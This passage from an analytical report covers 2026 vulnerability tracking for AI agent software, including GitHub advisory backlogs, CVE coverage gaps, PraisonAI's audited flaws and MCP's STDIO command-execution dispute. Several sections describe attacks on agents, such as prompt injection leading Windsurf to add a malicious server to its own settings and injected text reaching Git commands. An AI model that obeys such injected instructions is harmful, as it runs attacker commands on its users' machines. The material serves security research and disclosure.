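Neither figure is very informative about OpenClaw. All 265,041 unreviewed entries had come from the NVD, which covers every kind of software, while GitHub reviews only flaws in package types it supports, so most of those entries will never need a review. A repository advisory enters the central database only after GitHub has reviewed it, so an OpenClaw advisory still awaiting review wouldn't appear in the 8 per cent or in the remainder. From mid-2022 to August 2025, GitHub reviewed 95 per cent of repository advisories within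 five days.

GitHub's reviews later slowed. In their later study, Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, against fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. The median time between a maintainer's announcement and the advisory reaching the database rose from 0.4 days for repository advisories added in January to 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September. GitHub blamed the volume, having reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number. OpenClaw contributed more advisories than any other project, but they made up only 6 per cent of the year's total, so it can't have caused the delay alone. The delay also doesn't explain what people missed during the first surge, because until about April GitHub was reviewing advisories almost as soon as projects published them.

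The earlier study contains a simple model of how such a queue behaves. It gives the average time in days from the release of a fix to GitHub's review as

T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day and μ₁ is the number GitHub can review. In the second term, which covers flaws that appear first in the NVD, p is their share and 1/μ₂ is the extra time they take to reach the queue. With the values that fitted the data, 3.413 arrivals and 3.433 reviews a day, the first term comes to 50 days. The wait rises steeply as arrivals approach capacity, and in this model a 0.6 per cent increase in arrivals would make the queue grow without end.

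The real margin was surely wider, because the researchers chose μ₁ to reproduce an average inflated by some very long delays. The median time from fix to review for repository advisories was only two days. The model also doesn't account for GitHub's increased output in 2026. But it matches the general pattern observed, in which waits were short for years and then rose steeply within a few months. Advisories whose fixes credited an AI coding agent, the main subject of the later study, waited in the same queue and were reviewed no faster.

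### Does a GHSA need a CVE?

The rejected request started an argument among people who manage vulnerability data. Josh Bressers, vice-president of security at Anchore, a maker of software-scanning tools, thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody had offered to do the work. He was particularly concerned about organisations that "disregard anything that isn't a CVE". Scanners, company patching systems and compliance rules often start from CVE IDs. Bressers called this "an annoying reality" and said the more mature security teams he sees already use other identifiers.

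Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, asked why anyone needs a CVE ID for a flaw that already has a documented, public GHSA. He would treat all sources as equal instead of relying on one catalogue to establish which flaws exist. His team has put this view into practice with GCVE, which lets organisations issue their own identifiers. Leonardo Lanzi, head of the Italian research network's emergency team, added that a single catalogue is a single point of failure.

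Bressers and Dulaunoy disagree less than it seems, since Bressers was talking about the tools organisations have today and Dulaunoy about the ones they ought to have. For OpenClaw in March 2026, Bressers had the stronger case, because two-thirds of the advisories had no CVE record and CVE-based scanners would have missed them. Dulaunoy's approach would have brought the warnings sooner, without depending on a company whose customers happened to be interested in OpenClaw. But it requires matching names, versions and duplicates across sources, which Gamblin's tracker does for one product.

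Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued a notice about OpenClaw on 24 March that cited GHSAs, and began adding CVE numbers on 1 April, according to the copy kept by CIRCL (2026). It issued a second notice on 6 April and added the first CVE numbers two weeks later (CIRCL, 2026). Readers of the notices could update OpenClaw straight away, but those whose software needed a CVE ID had to wait for the numbers before they could match the flaws.

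## PraisonAI: flaws found by systematic audit

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running teams of AI agents. Like OpenClaw, it received advisories in bulk, and many of them explain in detail how the finder found the flaw. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa counted 120 advisories for PraisonAI in the first half of 2026, more than for any other project on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. GitHub published 38 of them on 18 June. Costa wrote the analysis for Safety, which sells a vulnerability database and so benefits when readers worry about gaps in CVE.

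Costa concluded from the detail and repeated format of these advisories that they came from systematic auditing. There was more than one auditor, since OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3511* (2026) credits Kai Aizen of SnailSploit and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-461* (2026) credits Lakshmikanthan K.

### One advisory, step by step

Several of the advisories trace untrusted input through the code, from the point where it enters (the source) to the point where it does harm (the sink). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-468* (2026) is a short example. It concerns PraisonAI's MCP server. A program that connects to the server should prove its identity with a token. The advisory follows the token through one file:

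1. At line 364, a function receives the token and has to decide whether it is valid.
2. At line 374, the function starts comparing the token with those it has stored. By default it has stored none, so it makes no comparison.
3. At line 381, having found no reason to object, the function reports that the token is valid.

The server therefore accepts tokens that nobody issued. The advisory suggests making the function reject any token it doesn't recognise, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in version 4.5.97. Costa notes that simple pattern-matching is less likely to catch this kind of flaw. No line contains an obviously dangerous command, so a reviewer has to work out what the function is for and check what happens when the list is empty.

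The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 (critical). According to the advisory, the server accepts connections from other computers by default. But OSV's *CVE-2026-61427*, which describes a later flaw in the same server, states that the default is to accept connections only from the computer it runs on. The default may have changed, or one description may be wrong. If the later description also held for the older versions, attackers could have reached far fewer installations than the score suggests.

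GitHub published the CVE record for the token flaw, CVE Program's *CVE-2026-34953* (2026), on 3 April, and the NVD received a copy within 23 minutes. The history in NVD's *CVE-2026-34953* lists only one later change, a Spanish translation of the description in July. It shows no added list of affected products for scanners to match.

The CVE record names no finder or tool and lists the discovery method as "UNKNOWN". Costa couldn't establish from the advisories whether the auditors used AI. The repeated format could have come from an AI tool filling in a template or a careful person using a checklist. The evidence that the maintainers used AI is better. *MervinPraison/PraisonAI — security scan* (2026) reports that in May PraisonAI's own triage agent wrote fixes for five reported problems in about 50 minutes, and the project's owner then reviewed and merged them.

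### How one flaw leads to another

Some of the June advisories were much longer. OSV's *GHSA-4qq2-2j2x-x62c* (2026) describes a flaw in PraisonAI's JavaScript edition, which Safety's PyPI count doesn't cover. A component for protecting MCP servers let developers choose a method for checking callers' credentials, but two of the methods accepted anything. The finder confirmed that two other methods rejected bad credentials, then tested every published version from 1.0.0 to 1.7.1 and found the flaw in the last seven.

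The same advisory explains why its flaw isn't a duplicate of CVE-2026-34953, which also involved unchecked credentials but was in the Python edition. For another flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3517* lists the finder's searches of the NVD, GitHub and the wider web for earlier reports. These checks save maintainers work when many reports arrive together.

Earlier advisories also gave finders ideas about where to look. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai package* includes several flaws that people found by checking whether a fix had reached every copy of a mistake:

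- After CVE-2026-40315, the maintainers corrected how PraisonAI built commands for one type of database. The code for nine others had the same fault, in 52 places.
- CVE-2026-44336 named four functions that opened files without checking their location. The maintainers fixed three, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026) covers the fourth and two similar ones.
- PraisonAI loaded and ran code from local files without adequate checks. Three CVE IDs and three releases later, a finder reported another part of the program that still did so.

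Some of the 120 advisories therefore describe related mistakes. Costa notes in PraisonAI's favour that all of them list a fixed version. This reflects well on the maintainers, but the listed version doesn't always fix the flaw completely. The advisory for CVE-2026-40151 lists 4.5.128 as the fixed version, yet someone later found that they could still use the agents without logging in, both in that version and in 4.6.57.

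### What Safety counted

Costa examined all 1,352 PyPI advisories that GitHub reviewed and published from January to June 2026, excluding withdrawn ones. Of these, 347 concerned AI tools. Their share of the monthly total rose from 16 per cent in January to 34 per cent in June. Of the AI tool advisories, 71 per cent were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 45 per cent of the rest.

Costa removed PraisonAI and counted again to test whether one project had produced the trend. AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects, so PraisonAI was not the sole cause. But Costa gives only the count, not the share of all PyPI advisories, so the result doesn't show whether advisories grew faster for the other AI projects than for the rest of PyPI.

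The number of advisories is a poor guide to how dangerous a package is. In one of Costa's examples, aiohttp, a widely used library for web connections, had 29 advisories, but only 3 per cent were high or critical, compared with 83 per cent for the PraisonAI project as a whole. Costa also checked 261 advisories for the seven most affected AI packages. All had a description of more than 200 characters, and 96 per cent gave a fixed version. This is good evidence that the records aren't junk, but it doesn't test whether their severity scores are right.

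### One in five without a CVE ID

Safety's figures make it possible to estimate what someone relying on CVE IDs would miss.

| Advisories | Total | Without a CVE ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 347 | 69 | 19.9% |
| Everything else | 1,005 | 98 | 9.8% |
| All | 1,352 | 167 | 12.4% |

Advisories for AI tools were about twice as likely as others to lack a CVE ID. They made up 26 per cent of all the advisories but 41 per cent of those without an ID.

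PraisonAI could explain much of this difference, but Costa didn't repeat the calculation without it. Removing its 120 advisories leaves 227 for other AI tools. If 47 of the 69 advisories without an ID were PraisonAI's, the other AI tools would have the same rate as everything else. If 38 were, the number published on 18 June, their rate would be 31 out of 227, or 14 per cent. The one-in-five figure is accurate for the half-year but may be too high for a typical AI project.

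Costa also writes that these advisories "never get a CVE", which is too strong. Corgea's *npm PraisonAI MCPSecurity Basic/OAuth authentication policies accept invalid credentials without validation* shows that the June flaw in PraisonAI's JavaScript edition eventually received an ID, CVE-2026-57134. *PraisonAI — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a site that compiles CVE data, dates that record to 15 September, 89 days after the advisory. It lists 16 more PraisonAI records published on 23 October, most of which match flaws on GitLab's list for the Python package. Some of Safety's 69 were probably waiting for an ID too. A scanner that relied on CVE IDs would still have given no warning all summer.

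### Why the rankings of flaw types differ

Costa found that the most common flaws in AI tools were failures to control who may do what. Missing authorisation accounted for 12 per cent of the tools' flaws and missing authentication for 8 per cent. Another 9 per cent let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. In web applications and frameworks, the most common flaw was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

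Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, reached a different ranking. They searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. The most common label was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Deserialisation turns stored data back into program objects, and a malicious file can use it to run code. Shifat and colleagues found no weakness type unique to language models.

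Advisory writers choose labels from CWE, which largely describes faults in ordinary code, so counting labels is unlikely to reveal a new kind of fault. GitHub's advisory form also has no field for whether a language model was involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 100 advisories and classified them using OWASP's list of ten risks for applications built on language models. They judged that 18 involved prompt injection and 20 involved giving a model too much freedom to act. They placed 44 in the largest group, supply-chain risk, which covers faulty or compromised models, data, tools and software components.

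*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software. Five researchers searched these records for flaws that an attacker could exploit only if a language model did something, such as writing code that the program then ran, and found 41. The paper's dataset, LiLCVE, combines these with 75 flaws in AI software that don't need a model's involvement, for a total of 116.

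| | Costa | Shifat and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they ranked | Advisories for AI tools on PyPI | GitHub advisories containing AI terms | Flaws that need a language model to act |
| Period | January to June 2026 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Number | 347 | 295 | 41 |
| Leading types | Access control, about a third | Code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialisation | Injection and code execution, 66% |

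Part of the disagreement comes from how people group the labels. Costa gets "roughly a third" by adding three kinds of access-control failure. The five injection types among Shifat and colleagues' ten most common labels add up to 95, or 32 per cent of their advisories if none has two of these labels. Each study's leading group is therefore about the same size, and each looks large because it combines several labels.

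The results also depend on which software is included. PraisonAI accounted for more than a third of Safety's AI advisories, and many of its flaws were missing login checks. Costa excluded PraisonAI from the trend but kept it in this ranking. Incorrect authorisation was the most common flaw in OpenClaw's advisories, which suggests that the pattern isn't unique to PraisonAI. Shifat and colleagues' keyword search included 35 advisories for packages that have little to do with language models.

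The labels are also imprecise. CVE-2026-34953 is titled an authentication bypass, meaning the server fails to establish who is calling, but it is labelled incorrect authorisation, meaning the server lets a known caller do too much. The similar flaw in the JavaScript edition has labels for both problems.

Ma and colleagues' ranking almost follows from their definition. If an attack has to pass through a model's output, the harm will often occur where the program runs that output as code or as a database query. They rated 21 of the 41 flaws critical. That rate is higher than the rate for other flaws in AI software by 15.5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but by 28.8 according to its main text. With only 41 cases, neither figure is very reliable.

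The more useful result is that these cases made up only 1.4 per cent of the records collected. Most published flaws in AI software would be flaws in any software. But vulnerability databases are a biased source for the exceptions, because vendors often decline to assign CVE numbers to prompt injections, as Anthropic, Google and GitHub did with Guan's. Ma and colleagues also left out cases with too little evidence.

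### More flaws, with no clear change in speed

Regardless of who audited PraisonAI, AI systems can now do similar work on a large scale. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines public records up to the end of October for the effects of this. Three of the paper's six authors work at NIST.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
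| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 in all of 2025 | 2,290 by October |
| Records rated high or critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| Median time from report to fix | 96 to 119 days each year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median time from CVE record to KEV listing | 2 to 5 days each year since 2022 | Within the same range |

The increase was larger than experts had expected. In April, Jerry Gamblin, who built the OpenClaw tracker, forecast 70,135 records for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Two-thirds of the growth came from six organisations that issue records, including GitHub and VulnCheck, which both issue them for flaws in agent frameworks. The increase also affected well-known products. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked 21 major organisations, including Microsoft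 and Apple, and found that in June they had more than 3.5 times as many high and critical CVEs as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April.

It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. Records that name an AI system as finder make up less than 3 per cent of the 2026 total, but that is a minimum because most records, like the one for PraisonAI's token flaw, name no tool. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, against 1.6 times for those from outside researchers and bounty programmes. Lbath and colleagues infer that AI has so far helped the owners of code most. In 2026, 70 per cent of credits went to people who had not been credited in any earlier CVE record, which suggests that finding flaws now takes less experience.

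The figures for fixing times come from 1,417 advisories by the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to produce a fix. They cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so an increase in neglected reports wouldn't change the median. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 cases. Google's Chrome team, by contrast, has become somewhat faster, and it fixed reports that named an AI as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days.

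Lbath and colleagues also compared what share of reports led to a fix. Maintainers had fixed 5 per cent of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported to them directly, 25 per cent of the 1,871 that an outside security firm had reviewed first, and 94 per cent of the 87 reported by Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent. They caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the age and severity of their reports. Maintainers have also had less time to fix recently reported flaws. Even so, the bulk programmes, including one that predates language models, had much lower fix rates than the selective ones.

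All 120 of PraisonAI's advisories list a fix, which makes it look like an exception. But maintainers often publish an advisory only once they have a fix, so any reports they ignored might not appear.

The steady time to attack is only partly reassuring, given what KEV leaves out. A median can also hide very fast attacks on single products such as Langflow. Lbath and colleagues say defenders may be coping with more flaws at the old pace, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale in ways these lists capture. Their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

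Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else is likely to find a flaw while the maintainers fix it. The use of AI to find flaws also weakens this assumption. An older estimate put the chance of rediscovery at about 5.7 per cent a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

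### The CVE Program's forum

On 30 July the CVE Program held an online forum on AI discovery of flaws, for which more than 700 people registered. According to the notes from CVE Program (2026), some speakers were calm about the expected flood of flaws. Gamblin used a nickname for that flood in the title of his talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that CVE exists to give flaws names, that more names don't mean more danger, and that only a small fraction of flaws need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

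Ben Edwards, who works with Gamblin at Empirical Security, saw signs of recent growth in the data from individual CNAs but warned against relying on anecdotes. He noted that AI findings must pass human review before becoming CVE records. This review has slowed publication less than one might expect. Lbath and colleagues put the monthly total at 16,949 in October, nearly four times January's.

The worried speakers mostly dealt with incoming reports. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation described open-source maintainers taking on much more work with little money or staff. Stig Palmquist, representing Perl's package archive, said that long AI-written reports could make real flaws harder to recognise. Daniel Larson of CISA said that the CNAs of last resort increasingly have to rule on flaws in abandoned projects, or rule with incomplete information because the supplier is too busy to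 help.

Hundreds of participants also answered a survey. Some had seen at least ten times as many reports as before. Many described false alarms, duplicates and burnout, and several said that wrong reports now look as professional as correct ones. Others found AI useful for reproducing flaws and drafting CVE records, and a minority had noticed no real change. The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and people with a problem to report were probably more likely to attend.

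Gamblin and Robinson can both be right, because Gamblin was talking about the danger to users and Robinson about the work for maintainers. The time to attack has stayed steady, which supports Gamblin. Robinson's view is supported by the small share of bulk reports that lead to fixes. Gamblin's advice is harder to follow for agent software, because security teams need reliable severity scores, product lists and reports of attacks to pick out the few urgent flaws, and records for agent frameworks often lack some of these.

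Severity scores may be getting less reliable too. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without working through the criteria. If AI tools wrote many of the reports in Safety's data, the 71 per cent rated high or critical may be somewhat inflated.

### Letting AI companies number what they find

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's work on vulnerability disclosure, said in April that AI companies should be better represented in the CVE Program, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The program has since drawn up rules for a six-month pilot that lets leading AI companies become CNAs for flaws they discover in other people's software. The companies must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and name the weakness type and affected versions. They should also propose a fix where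 feasible, unless the maintainers don't want one.

The CVE Program's rules also limit when a participating company may assign an ID itself:

- If the supplier is a CNA, the company may not assign one.
- If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA first, unless its terms are too restrictive.
- If the supplier isn't a CNA, the company must tell it that it can choose any CNA. After 72 hours, if no other CNA has acted, the company can assign an ID and publish the record.

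The 72-hour rule could narrow the gap Safety measured. If a participating company had found the June flaw in PraisonAI's JavaScript edition, it could have published a CVE record within days of contacting the maintainers, instead of 89 days after the advisory. The rules also call for an ID for every qualifying flaw a participant makes public, however minor.

But three days is very little time for a volunteer who has just received dozens of reports. The rule allows publication before a fix is ready, although under other parts of the pilot, companies should notify suppliers before disclosure and avoid exposing unfixed flaws where they can. A company that followed only the 72-hour rule could reveal a flaw to attackers before it is fixed.

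Participants must also check for duplicates, which is difficult even within one company. Anthropic (2026) lowered three of the totals on its disclosure dashboard in November, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its own earlier findings.

The pilot also tells companies not to assign an ID when an attack would work only in a set-up that is unsupported or rarely matters in practice. This should keep out some of the trivial findings that maintainers complain about, but it requires judgement about how people use the software. The finder of the June flaw acknowledged that PraisonAI's own server didn't use the faulty component by default. Developers could add the component to protect their own servers, and it would fail only if they chose one of the two broken settings. Companies might disagree about whether that danger is realistic enough to need an ID or whether a GitHub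 advisory is sufficient.

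## MCP: flaws spread over thousands of small servers

PraisonAI's 120 advisories all concerned one project, whose maintainers released fixes. Flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are harder to track because its parts have many owners. The specification defines how agents and tools exchange messages, and official software development kits (SDKs) provide code for implementing it in languages such as Python and TypeScript. There are also a few reference servers, including Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Thousands of other servers come from separate maintainers.

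Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By August 2026, the official registry listed 21,643 servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the typical server had one GitHub star, a measure of popularity. The entries for 2,548 servers linked to code repositories that no longer existed, and another 4,453 had no usable GitHub link.

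Even when the code is easy to find, there may be nobody to receive a report. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported 68 flaws in MCP servers and found that most of the developers were individuals, many without a security contact. A maintainer who doesn't answer won't ask GitHub for a CVE ID, so the finder has to try MITRE or another CNA.

### Bugs in a single package

MCP flaws can still get clear records. One example is a flaw in mcp-remote, a small program that lets applications such as Claude Desktop use MCP servers on other computers. Researcher Or Peles of JFrog, a software security company, found that a malicious server could make mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer, because mcp-remote didn't properly check the login page address that the server supplied.

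JFrog is a CNA, so it could assign the CVE ID itself. It reserved CVE-2025-6514 on 23 June 2025 and published the record on 9 July (GCVE, 2025). JFrog's advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), came out the same day and rates the flaw 9.6 (critical). Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 of mcp-remote are vulnerable. JFrog thanked Glen Maddern, the main maintainer, for promptly fixing the flaw in 0.1.16. GitLab links the CVE ID to a GHSA and lists the same versions.

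Someone watching only CVE records would have missed very little here. The main problem is that OSV's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), links the flaw to a repository under the GitHub account "punkpeye", although the fix is in Maddern's repository, under "geelen". A tool that matched only the repository address in that entry could miss the flaw.

Anthropic's Git server, mcp-server-git, also had flaws with ordinary CVE records. CVE-2025-68144 covers two tools that passed text from the agent to Git commands without checking it. An attacker who influenced that text, for instance through prompt injection, could run commands on the developer's computer. CVE-2025-68145 covers a setting that limits the server to one repository. The server didn't properly check whether requested paths were inside that repository. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that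 Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17.

In all three cases, somebody owned the faulty code, accepted that it was faulty and released a new version.

### The dispute over STDIO

An MCP server can run on a remote computer or on the same computer as the agent. The agent's software starts a local server by running a command from the software's settings, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO). Anyone who can change that command can therefore run a program of their choice on the computer.

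In April 2026 OX Security, which sells tools for securing software, said MCP's design has a critical flaw. According to its report *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the official SDKs run whatever command they receive, so every developer who builds on them inherits the risk. OX counted more than 150 million downloads of affected software, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

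The last figure is an upper limit, and it doesn't show how many installations let a stranger change the command. A person who sets up a local server on her own laptop chooses the command herself. The danger arises when a product lets other people choose it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways this happened:

- A web page for adding MCP servers accepted any command, in some products without a login.
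- Upsonic and Flowise, two agent frameworks, allowed only certain programs, but an attacker could use those programs to run other commands.
- DocsGPT and Letta hid the STDIO option from their web pages but still accepted it in requests sent directly to the server.
- Prompt injection made the coding tool Windsurf add a malicious server to its own settings, a pattern Rehberger had found in other coding agents.

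OX showed that the problem could be exploited in practice by running commands on six live platforms. It also reported that 9 of 11 MCP directories accepted a harmless test version of a malicious server.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. OX reports that Anthropic considered the STDIO design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the commands. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes this explanation to OX and says the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". Anthropic issued no separate public statement, and OX says Anthropic did not object to publication.

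Other organisations also rejected OX's reports, and OX groups their reasons into three. Some said their products exist to run users' code. Others said they supplied only the connection, so developers who used it had to secure their own products. A third group relied on sandboxes, which isolate the code from other users' data. OX accepts that a good sandbox does this, but notes that an attacker could still use the computer for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

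| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| CVE ID; OX listed a fix in April | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| CVE ID; the maintainers added a warning | Upsonic |
| CVE ID; OX listed the flaw in April only as reported | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
| CVE ID; not on OX's April list | Flowise, LangBot |
| No CVE ID in OX's advisory | Langflow, Letta and three products OX doesn't name |
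| Report rejected | MCP itself, LangChain's MCP adapter, FastMCP, NVIDIA's agent toolkit, Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and others |

OX told SecurityWeek that MCP's design "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". It wanted the SDKs to run only commands declared in a manifest or on an approved list. OX's own findings weaken the case for an approved list, since it bypassed the lists in both Upsonic and Flowise. A manifest would be stricter, but could make it harder for users to add their own servers. OX also says a change to the SDKs would protect every product "instantly", but each product's maintainers would first have to adopt the new version.

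Anthropic has the better argument about where the error occurs. The SDK has to run a program to start a local server, and it can't check whether the command came from the computer's owner or a stranger, though the product using the SDK often can. But OX is right that many developers made the same mistake, which suggests that the SDKs made it too easy or lacked clear enough warnings.

### One CVE ID or many

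Under the CVE rules, vulnerable code that several products share gets one ID, but each product that implements a specification insecurely gets its own ID if it could have implemented it securely. One record for the SDKs would therefore make sense if running an unchecked command is a flaw in the SDKs, but each product needs its own record if the flaw is letting strangers choose the command.

The second approach fits the STDIO case better, because LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT fixed their products without any change to MCP. It is also what happened. OX's advisory has 17 product entries, 12 of them with CVE IDs. It lists five more CVE IDs for flaws that other researchers had already reported and that have the same cause, including one in Cursor and one in the chat application LibreChat.

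Separate records let each product's users see which version to install, but they make the common cause hard to see. Someone who read the LibreChat record in January would have had no particular reason to check LiteLLM. A scanner would not alert a developer starting a new product with the same SDK, because there is no vulnerable SDK version to match. OX's advisory showed the connection better than the CVE records did, although its April list mistakenly gave Jaaz and Bisheng the same ID.

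Users of products without a CVE ID were worse off. OX reported that Letta had fixed its hosted service but that every self-hosted version was still vulnerable. People running those versions had no CVE record to alert them and, at that point, no fixed version to install.

A weakness in a shared SDK can get its own CVE ID if the maintainers accept that the SDK is at fault. He et al. describe CVE-2025-66414, which covers the official TypeScript SDK. The SDK's HTTP connections had no default protection against DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious website reach services on a visitor's own computer. Version 1.24.0 turned the protection on. Because the record covered the SDK, any project that listed the SDK as a dependency could get an alert. The maintainers could make this change without removing anything users needed, whereas STDIO exists to start programs.

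It isn't clear who would decide a similar case now. Anthropic's scope as a CNA covers its own open-source projects, but MCP belongs to a foundation, so another organisation might claim the right to decide first.

### What CVE contains about MCP

CVE records have no standard field for the protocol a product uses, so anyone looking for MCP flaws has to search the text. Researchers at Visa and Palo Alto Networks (He et al.) searched for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" in CVE records disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. They found 119 records and removed 11 that were duplicates, reserved or rejected. Of the remaining 108, 72 had no clear connection to the protocol. "MCP" also appears in records about chip packaging, Linux drivers and industrial control systems.

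They then removed eight records that weren't about a specific MCP component and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. That left 24:

| Classification | Records |
|---|---|
| Severity | 14 critical, 7 high, 2 medium, 1 low |
| Component | 11 in servers, 8 in clients (the programs that connect to servers), 5 in SDKs |
| Most common types | 7 command injection, 5 path traversal, 4 other remote code execution |
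| Cause (some records have more than one) | 18 poor checking of input, 4 poor access control, 3 gaps in the protocol |

The severity figures probably overstate how dangerous MCP flaws usually are, because people are more likely to request a CVE ID for a serious flaw. The ratings are also uncertain. The paper calls CVE-2025-68144 critical, but its reference list gives it a CVSS score in the high-severity range.

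The dataset is missing some high-severity MCP flaws, although according to the paper's abstract the filtering kept all those known from public advisories. It omits CVE-2025-6514, the mcp-remote flaw, even though the paper cites JFrog's article about it. It also omits CVE-2025-49596, which the paper itself calls critical. That flaw is in MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing servers. GitLab scores it 9.6 and lists 0.14.1 as the fixed version. The dataset has two of the five earlier STDIO flaws on OX's list. Two reviewers checked 30 of the excluded records, which was too few to catch every mistake.

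He and colleagues note that some useful details aren't consistently available, including the exact versions affected, links to the code changes that fixed the flaw, and how hard the flaw is to exploit. Flaws that maintainers fixed without announcing them are missing altogether.

Twenty of the 24 entries have only a year as their disclosure date. The team entered 14 flaws as 1 January 2025, which created a false peak in its chart. The sources the team used seem to be the reason the full dates are missing, since official CVE records include a publication time, given to the millisecond in the record for mcp-remote.

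The paper also gives contradictory version information for CVE-2026-0621, a flaw that can make the TypeScript SDK stop responding. It lists versions up to and including 1.25.1 as vulnerable, but gives 1.25.1 as the fix. A developer who followed its advice to install at least 1.25.1 might still have the flaw. The dataset is a useful starting point for research, but anyone deciding what to update should check the original advisory.

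### Servers that disappear

Many MCP servers run on the internet, where users connect to an address without seeing which version of the software runs there. In July 2026 Padilla, an independent researcher, searched for these servers using eleven sources, including package registries, website certificates and internet scanners, then contacted each candidate to check that it used MCP.

| Scan | Servers confirmed |
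|---|---|
| 15 July | 72 |
| 18 July | 140 |
| 21 July | 464 |
| 24 July | 296 |

After removing duplicates, Padilla had 640 servers and tested 414 of them with an automated tool. The rest had gone offline, refused the connection or replied in a form the tool couldn't use. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and judged 68 to be reportable vulnerabilities.

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) were missing three days later. Some were probably temporary test versions or programs on developers' laptops, and others may have been offline only briefly. The missing servers weren't necessarily fixed, because a developer can put the same code online at another address. The servers that Padilla's software rated most dangerous disappeared less often, with only 9 of 41 missing from the later scan.

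This makes flaws hard to report and track. A researcher who finds a flaw may have no server to retest a few days later. A user who connected to the server has no version number to compare with an advisory. Even if the code has a CVE record, the record doesn't list the addresses where that code was running.

Padilla documented the 68 flaws as GitHub Security Advisories and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. At the time of the paper, 19 were public and 49 were still private, with a batch due out in October. Some maintainers fixed their servers within a day, while others didn't respond for weeks. Some had abandoned their projects, which were still running online. When a project had no way to receive private reports, Padilla opened a public issue on its page, which can alert attackers that the project has a flaw.

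The paper describes three of the flaws in detail and gives each a GHSA number but no CVE ID. One server let users alter a database query, and another inserted users' text into the model's standing instructions. The maintainers of both released fixes. The third server would fetch any web address, including the internal one from which programs on Amazon's cloud can obtain credentials. To avoid collecting real credentials, Padilla tested this by timing the request. It took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, so Padilla inferred that the server could reach the address. The delay suggests the server tried to connect but doesn't prove it got an answer. The fix limited the server to approved sites.

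Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8 per cent) didn't use OAuth, a standard system for granting access. The newsletter of Adversa AI, a security company, described these servers as having "no authentication at all", but some used access tokens or keys instead. Only one scan counted the servers that let anyone use their tools without credentials, and it found 106 out of 464.

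MCP's designers first planned for local servers, which rely on the computer's own protections. The specification makes OAuth optional for servers on the internet, and as with STDIO, it is hard to say whose product would get a CVE ID for that choice.

### Servers that change under the same name

Registry entries last longer than many running servers, but what they refer to can change. Kraishan collected all 72,606 server version records in the official registry and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or internet address. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was "silent", meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

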